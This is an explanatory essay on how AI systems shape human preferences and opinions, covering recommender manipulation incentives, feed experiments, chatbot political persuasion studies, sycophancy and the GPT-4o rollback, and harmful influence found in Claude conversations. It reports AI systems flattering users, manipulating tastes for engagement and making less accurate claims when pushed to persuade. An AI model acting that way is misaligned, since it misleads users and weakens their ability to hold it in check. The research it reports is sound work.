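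Initial reward, which judges outcomes by the user's original preferences, can still give a system reason to influence users, even though their later preferences don't count. A user who already liked conspiracy videos when the system first learned their preferences would keep getting them, and if they lost interest by chance, the best policy would be to revive that interest. Asking users for their preferences again every year may not help, because the person they have become will ask for the same thing (the reflexivity problem).

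Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him to continue because, by his original standards, everything is going well.

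Using the preferences that someone would have had without the system avoids some of this lock-in, since people change by themselves. It does not help the poet, whose ambition would have stayed the same if nobody had encouraged him. A stricter version would protect him by forbidding any influence on how preferences develop, but it would also rule out much of what a therapy chatbot or a tutor is meant to do. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy the stricter version allows is to do nothing.

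Privileged reward works well if somebody picks the right preferences, but picking them is the original problem in a different form. The poet's case is also a problem here, because even if his ambition is the correct standard, serving it would turn him into someone who rejects it.

The last notion is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" is short for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person the system could produce rates a policy at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system has to choose one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For the article reader, this rules out even one clip, because the original user would lose half a point. But if the recommender could find better articles, worth 1.5 points to the original user, it could show them, because the clip watcher would still get nothing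 from articles and so would be no worse off.

This rule is a sensible minimum for a system that nobody fully trusts. Oddly, though, it also gives a veto to versions of the user that only manipulation could produce. The more ways a system has of warping people, the more warped versions it has to satisfy, and the less it can do. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too restrictive. They suggest that if the only policy that passes is doing nothing, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

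### Shorter horizons and clickbait

The simplest remedy is a shorter horizon. It works for the article reader, because a recommender that considers one step at a time will show articles forever. But if a friend sent this user a single clip, the same recommender would switch to clips and never go back, because a clip would then score 2 and an article nothing. It would keep feeding the new taste even though it had not caused the change.

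Some harmful influence is rewarded within a single step. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the next recommendation a little less. A system that counts only the first click will use clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A long horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but creates one for slower kinds of influence, so no horizon length is safe in general.

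### Simulated users in 2022

Two years before the formal model, an overlapping team tested the basic idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). They used a simulation because researchers cannot check an estimate against a real person's true preferences.

Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and the user liked posts more the closer they lay to that direction. At each step, the user saw a list of posts and picked one, with a higher chance of picking a post they liked. Their taste then moved towards one the feed seemed likely to satisfy, an assumption adapted from an economic theory in which people choose convenient preferences. All users' tastes started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender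 could gain by moving tastes there.

They then compared a recommender trained for the next click with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement. They scored each against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences users would have developed with a feed of random posts, which stood in for having no recommender. They also trained versions of both systems to do well on all three scores at once, which penalised them for shifting users' preferences.

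| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next click, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement and drove users' tastes into a narrow band far from where they had started. The choices it led users to make had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The next-click recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

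The penalty substantially reduced this problem. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent that the paper describes as slight. That puts the penalised long-run system behind even the ordinary next-click one, and a company that depends on engagement would need a strong reason to accept it.

Real platforms can record users' clicks but not their tastes, so the team also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of the lists users were shown and the choices they made, to infer how their tastes would change. A penalised recommender trained on the network's predictions did almost as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. The method requires a sufficiently accurate model of how people choose from a list, which is hard to get for real users.

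The simulation shows that ordinary training can produce a system that finds and uses an incentive to manipulate users where one exists, but it is not evidence that real recommenders change people's preferences. The researchers gave their simulated users changeable tastes and, as they acknowledge, set up the environment so that a long-run system would act on this incentive. Finding out whether the incentive exists on a real platform requires experiments on real people.

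### The 2020 election studies

In the first large test, during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their hostility towards the other party did not detectably change. Related experiments that altered how much people saw from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

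This may be a less serious problem for the theory than it first appears, because these people had already been using algorithmic feeds. If a feed had changed them earlier and the change lasted, switching it off for a while would also have shown no effect.

### Two experiments on X

Researchers have since run two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's own feeds during the 2024 election campaign. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and the journal *Science* published it in 2025. Affective polarisation is hostility towards people in the opposing party.

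The 1,256 people who finished the experiment had installed a browser extension that sent posts to a language model for scoring. The model checked for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to political opponents, such as support for violence, and flagged political posts with at least four. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feed order was unaltered.

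Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). A summary of the published version by Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, gives about two degrees in each direction. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

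Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility, which makes them sound larger than two degrees out of 100. Nobody knows how long the shifts lasted, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. While scrolling through the more hostile feed, people also reported about five points more anger and four points more sadness out of 100, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions.

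The engagement results matter more for the theory. Neither group differed significantly from its controls in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. The experiment therefore supports step 2 of the argument, if feelings count as tastes, but does not clearly support step 3, because people who had become colder towards their opponents were not measurably more valuable to X. A week may be too short to tell, and the study could have missed small differences.

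The second experiment was larger and longer, and it helps to explain the 2020 result. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

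Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. That is below the 0.2 usually called small, and means that about 55 per cent of them were more conservative than the average person in the comparison group. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on these opinions. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change in either case.

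Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people followed. Among users new to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see those accounts' posts. Stopping an influence to see what happens, the test suggested in the previous section, would therefore miss much of the effect here, because the algorithm had already changed which posts people would see without it.

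The same could have happened on Facebook and Instagram before 2020, though nobody has shown that it did. On X, no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist depends on comparing two different sets of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but other differences, such as a stronger wish for control, might still explain part of it.

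Experiments in which people left Facebook offer some support, but it is indirect because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving lowered reported support for Trump, though not by enough to pass the researchers' own threshold for significance.

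### Whether anyone measured preferences

The experiments mostly measured opinions, feelings and engagement. The 2023 experiment came closest to measuring a preference, by asking people to rank policy areas by importance. The new algorithm users gave higher priority, by 0.11 standard deviations, to issues that Republicans consider important, including immigration and crime. Such a ranking is a stated preference, and following an account is a choice. But someone who has read a month of posts about crime may rank it higher because they now think there is more of it, just as the nurse in the first section changed her mind after reading an inspection report.

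Neither experiment on X measured whether people endorsed the way they had changed, or whether they cared more or less about broad goals such as security. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues are more malleable than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. That would explain why party loyalty did not change. Unchanged loyalty would also fit the fixed-nature view, and a seven-week experiment is too short to distinguish slow change from no change.

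The results also don't show that X's algorithm changed people because changing them increased engagement. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who switched the algorithm on, but the algorithmic feed was also more entertaining, and its posts had almost five times as many likes on average. People may have used X more because the feed suited the tastes they already had. The algorithm's conservative tilt might come from optimizing for engagement or from the wishes of X's owner, Elon Musk. A study of Twitter's first feed algorithm, from 2016, found a tilt to the right long before Musk bought the company, which makes the second explanation somewhat less likely.

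To test the theory directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a recommender that optimizes for either the next click or long-run clicks, measure their preferences off the platform before and after, and check whether the people whose preferences changed went on to click more. The 2022 simulations compared these two kinds of recommender, but only on simulated users that the researchers had programmed to change.

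## Chatbots that change political opinions

Voters who dislike what a technology is doing to their country can elect a government that will restrict it, so their opinions are one of the most direct checks on disruptive change. The feeds on X shifted some opinions slightly over several weeks. A chatbot can argue with one voter at a time and answer each objection. In experiments, a single conversation often shifts opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale, though most of that shift disappears within a year.

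### 707 issues and 19 models

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

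The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group. GPT-4.5 shifted them by 10.5 points, Grok-3 by 9.1, and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Larger models were generally more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But the two versions of GPT-4o differed by about three points although they were probably the same size, so what developers do to a model after its initial training can matter more than its size.

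The researchers tried some of this extra training themselves. They built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would most change the participant's mind, and had the chatbot send that one. With this method, a small, freely available model moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign that the big AI companies turned away could therefore get similar results by running a model on its own computers.

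### Facts on request

Of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues compared, giving people plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was just told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to participants' moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than that plain instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

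Personal targeting, in which a system fits its argument to someone's age, politics or personality, added very little, although people have worried about it more than any other technique. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no version gained more than one point.

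That doesn't mean the models ignored the person they were talking to. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Part of the reason may be that people in a conversation say what bothers them, so the model can supply the facts they want without knowing anything else about them. (Nine minutes of conversation also has room for far more facts than 200 words.)

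An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate overall. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion, because telling one model to make things up did not significantly change its persuasiveness. It seems more likely that accuracy fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

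Claims can change what someone supports without changing their values, as the inspection report changed the nurse's choice. The experiments did not measure values, so they can't show that values stayed the same, but the results can be explained without a change in values. This is only partly reassuring, because a fixed human nature would not protect voters from false claims. A voter who backs a policy because they were falsely told it would shorten hospital waiting lists may end up supporting something that works against what they want.

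### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled human persuaders, who can also recite facts, could persuade people as well as AI models. The researchers randomly matched participants with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation about one of ten British policies. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

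The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI, and the best debater won £1,000. Another group had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. A third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

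| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

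The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

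The typed format suited the AI, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared text. Everyone in the study was also talking to a stranger, and a voter's sister or doctor might be much more persuasive than a world champion debater.

### A pound for Save the Children

Changing an opinion on a survey requires no sacrifice, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would give away money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

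Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Donating is a real choice, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than changing a vote.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. Conversations with a lot of information were also better at changing opinions than at getting people to act.

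### Choosing between candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can change preferences between candidates, which are closer to votes than opinions on policy are. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, voters talked to a model that openly argued for one candidate. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris model in the American experiment moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. The website also reports that the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, and that the shifts in Canada and Poland were about ten points.

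The Americans may have changed their opinions less because they already knew so much about the candidates, especially Trump, that they learned little from a few minutes of facts. If so, voters are hardest to influence on questions they have argued about for years and easier to influence on new ones. That is a problem if the new question is how to regulate a technology few of them have thought about.

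### How long the changes lasted

An earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence, while a control group discussed something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, as Science News reported in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*.

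*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper because the authors had screened out participants inconsistently, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and both the 20 per cent reduction and the effect at two months remain.

Political opinions seem to drift back faster. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that Lin and colleagues' shifts in candidate preference had shrunk to about a third some weeks later. In the longest follow-up, 2,782 participants from the contest with the debaters rated the same policies again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's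 effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the people from the charity experiment a new pound after about four and a half months, and those who had talked to the AI no longer donated detectably more.

Nobody has tested why the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer. One possible explanation is that people who learn that a piece of evidence is fake have little reason to believe it again, whereas people who follow politics soon hear the other side of a policy argument. A single conversation provides no continuing source of influence like the new accounts that people kept following because of X's algorithm. No one yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain a change in opinion, increase it, or have less effect each time.

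### A 52 to 48 majority

Suppose a country is voting on a law to restrict AI companions, and 52 per cent of voters support it. An opponent of the law runs a chatbot that argues against it. To turn the experimental results into votes, assume the following:

- A given share of voters each have one conversation with the chatbot, and nobody argues back for the law.
- Those voters hold the same mix of opinions as everyone else, and are as easy to persuade as the people in the experiments.
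- The conversation moves them 12 points on average.
- 40 per cent of the shift is left after a month and 14 per cent after ten months.
- For every point that is left, one in 100 of those voters changes sides.
- Everyone votes according to their opinion, turnout stays the same, and nobody passes the arguments on to friends.

The lost support is then the share of voters reached, times 12 points, times the fraction of the shift that remains. If the chatbot reaches 8 per cent of voters a month before the vote, the law loses 0.08 × 12 × 0.4, or about 0.4 points, and still passes by 51.6 to 48.4.

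Surveys differ on how many Americans use AI to get election information. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8 per cent of American adults used chatbots for this. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites another survey in which two in five Americans had searched for election information with "AI tools", a phrase that respondents may have taken to include the AI summaries in search results.

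| Time of conversation | Points left at the vote | Result if 8% are reached | Result if 40% are reached | Share needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the vote | 12 | 51.0 to 49.0 | 47.2 to 52.8 | 17% |
| A month before | 4.8 | 51.6 to 48.4 | 50.1 to 49.9 | 42% |
| Ten months before | 1.7 | 51.9 to 48.1 | 51.3 to 48.7 | More than everyone |

On these assumptions, a chatbot could overturn the majority only if it reached many people shortly before the vote. The least certain assumption is that one voter in 100 changes sides for each point of average shift in opinion. The true rate depends on how many voters are close to the middle, and it may be higher. Among people in the 2026 experiments who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, although the AI's average shift was only a few points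 larger. If two voters in 100 changed sides per point, every swing in the table would double, and reaching 8 per cent just before the vote would almost produce a tie.

The assumption that nobody argues back, by contrast, overstates the effect. Supporters of the law could run a chatbot too, and if it were as persuasive and reached as many people, the two effects would roughly cancel out. The net effect would then depend on whether one side had a better model or more money. Companies that build the models can also decide which positions the models will argue for, and those companies would have a stake in the result of a vote about restricting AI.

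### Chatbots in real elections

The people in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys, and in the 2026 studies of policy opinions they typically spent 14 minutes on the conversation. Few voters would talk that long with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Of the 8 per cent in Pew Research Center's survey, three-quarters wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, but only 40 per cent (about 3 per cent of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote.

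People who use chatbots regularly are more likely to ask them for voting advice. Yale researchers studied about 2,500 weekly users before the American midterm elections of November 2026, and 36 per cent asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. Such advice could help people vote for what they already want if it is accurate, but the researchers did not check its accuracy.

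NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven chatbots' answers about the midterms. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or wrong, and 5.9 per cent could have misled someone into, for example, missing a deadline. A person misled in this way can lose their vote without changing their opinion.

A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade may have little effect on how people vote. In the weeks around California's November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot that answered questions from the official voter guide, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. Those given the chatbot were better at answering detailed questions about the measures, but the chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how they voted.

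Some campaigns do try to persuade voters with AI. Before the 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters the group had identified as undecided and offer to answer questions about her record, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* explains that a human usually writes the first message in such campaigns and the AI takes over if the voter replies, so it only talks to people willing to answer a political text. It's hard to say how many campaigns do this. Taylor won, but we can't tell from her victory whether the assistant helped. To find out, a campaign would have to text a randomly chosen half of its list and then survey both halves after the election.

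## Assistants shaped by user approval, and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

A voter in Wisconsin could ignore a text from a stranger whose aim was obvious, but people choose their everyday assistants, and many enjoy talking to them. This is a problem for the idea that people's preferences limit disruption, because few people refuse what they like. In 2025 and 2026, some ChatGPT users campaigned against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a model known for telling people what they wanted to hear.

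### How ratings reward flattery

A chatbot's developer first trains a model to predict text, then scores its replies and trains it to produce more replies like the high-scoring ones. Part of the score usually comes from people, either paid raters who compare replies or users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People can't rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict people's ratings.

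This can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. It can happen without anyone intending it, because if people press thumbs-up a little more often when a reply takes their side, training will favour such replies.

Suppose the nurse texts her father that she is moving to Bristol. He is hurt, and she asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. The chatbot could reply candidly that he deserved a phone call, or flatter her by saying that she did what was right for her. Experts give the candid reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 5, while users give the candid reply 6 and the flattering one 9. (These scores are invented.) The developer combines the two sets of scores, and which reply comes out ahead depends on how much weight the users' scores get.

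| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

A modest change in the weights reverses the outcome, even though the experts' and users' standards stay the same. Unlike the long-run recommenders discussed earlier, the system can gain from flattering the nurse without changing her, because she already likes to hear that she was right.

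### Four days in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

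In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This assessment fits the arithmetic above.

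User approval also misled OpenAI during testing. A small number of users tried the update before launch and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The quick reversal is some evidence that people can notice an influence they don't want. But this change was crude and arrived overnight, so people who had used ChatGPT before the update could compare the two versions, though new users could not. The same change spread over a year might have drawn much less attention.

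### The model's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users objected strongly, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

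OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the retirement on 29 January. Developers could still use the model through the API, which lets outside software send requests to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the retirement as the end of API access, but OpenAI said in both its announcement and its help page that API access continued. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were trying to make their own replacements.

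OpenAI's main evidence that few people would miss GPT-4o was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. One in a thousand of those would be 800,000 people, though the daily number must have been lower, since not everyone uses ChatGPT every day. The percentage probably understates how popular GPT-4o was with those who could use it. OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers, so if the total included free users, most of the people counted could not have chosen it.

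The #keep4o campaign was about more than companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. Many paying customers objected to losing the ability to choose a model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

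*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Of these, 15 per cent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and another 10 per cent were about users' rights and the governance of AI. Some users did grieve, however. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "I cried all morning," and compared the model to a friend of the heart.

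OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o despite the campaign to keep it, but says the campaigners' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought improvements to personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The taste that GPT-4o had satisfied, and perhaps helped to create, therefore affected the models people used later, including people who had never tried GPT-4o.

### Quarrels discussed with a flattering chatbot

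Whether users' approval is a good guide depends on what users reward. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what they reward in personal advice, where there is often no fact to check and flattery is harder to spot.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. Among replies that took a clear position, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models also approved of 47 per cent of the harmful acts on which they took a position. The acts tested included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

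These tests used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in the preprint of the same title. That version predated the update that OpenAI withdrew, yet the researchers easily found quarrels in which it defended someone whom readers had blamed. Restoring an earlier version removed the April behaviour but did not eliminate sycophancy.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot either to support the participant or to disapprove. Afterwards everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been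 and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers are the differences between people who got support and people who got criticism. Those with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. In the supported group, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent in the criticised group. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

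Participants rated the supportive adviser's answers as better, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Many called it objective or fair. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement, so the labels that regulators often propose may do little to reduce that effect.

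The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the study had no neutral adviser. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table therefore compares a chatbot that sided with participants with one that condemned their behaviour, and some of the gap may come from people whom the critical chatbot persuaded to feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. That is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison still doesn't show how much harm ordinary flattery does compared with balanced advice.

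Another weakness of the live experiment is that the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous disputes and nobody independent judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined quarrels don't have this problem, because readers had already reached a verdict, but people may care less about a quarrel that isn't theirs.

A single conversation changed people's moral judgements about their own conduct, at least for a few minutes, even though the chatbot had no moral position to promote. (A later section covers chatbots that argue for one.) Participants could not have used their satisfaction to tell good advice from bad, because they were most satisfied with the adviser that made them least willing to repair the relationship.

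### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Outside the laboratory, people can ask a chatbot anything, come back for months and ignore its advice. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of harmful influence in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions go against those values. Each could happen to the nurse. Claude might agree, without evidence, that her new colleagues are plotting against her. She might let it decide whether leaving her father is selfish. Or she might send him a message Claude wrote that she would not stand by.

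Under this definition, someone who sees the facts clearly and acts on their own values is not disempowered, even if an AI changed what they chose to do or they lost a skill they no longer need. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, occasionally asking Claude's opinion counted as mild. Systematically handing moral judgement over to Claude, for example by telling it that no other ethical guidance could be trusted, counted as severe.

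A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, most of them technical, and a larger one rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates below are rough.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

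Rates were highest for personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health and the same share of those about society and culture. The figure was under 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore low partly because many people use Claude to write code, and it could be much higher for a service that people use mainly for companionship.

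When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily, and it rarely made things up. In some of the worst cases, it agreed with people who believed that relatives, employers or intelligence services were persecuting them. Users usually took an active part, asking for verdicts on partners and relatives and for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages, and they seldom pushed back.

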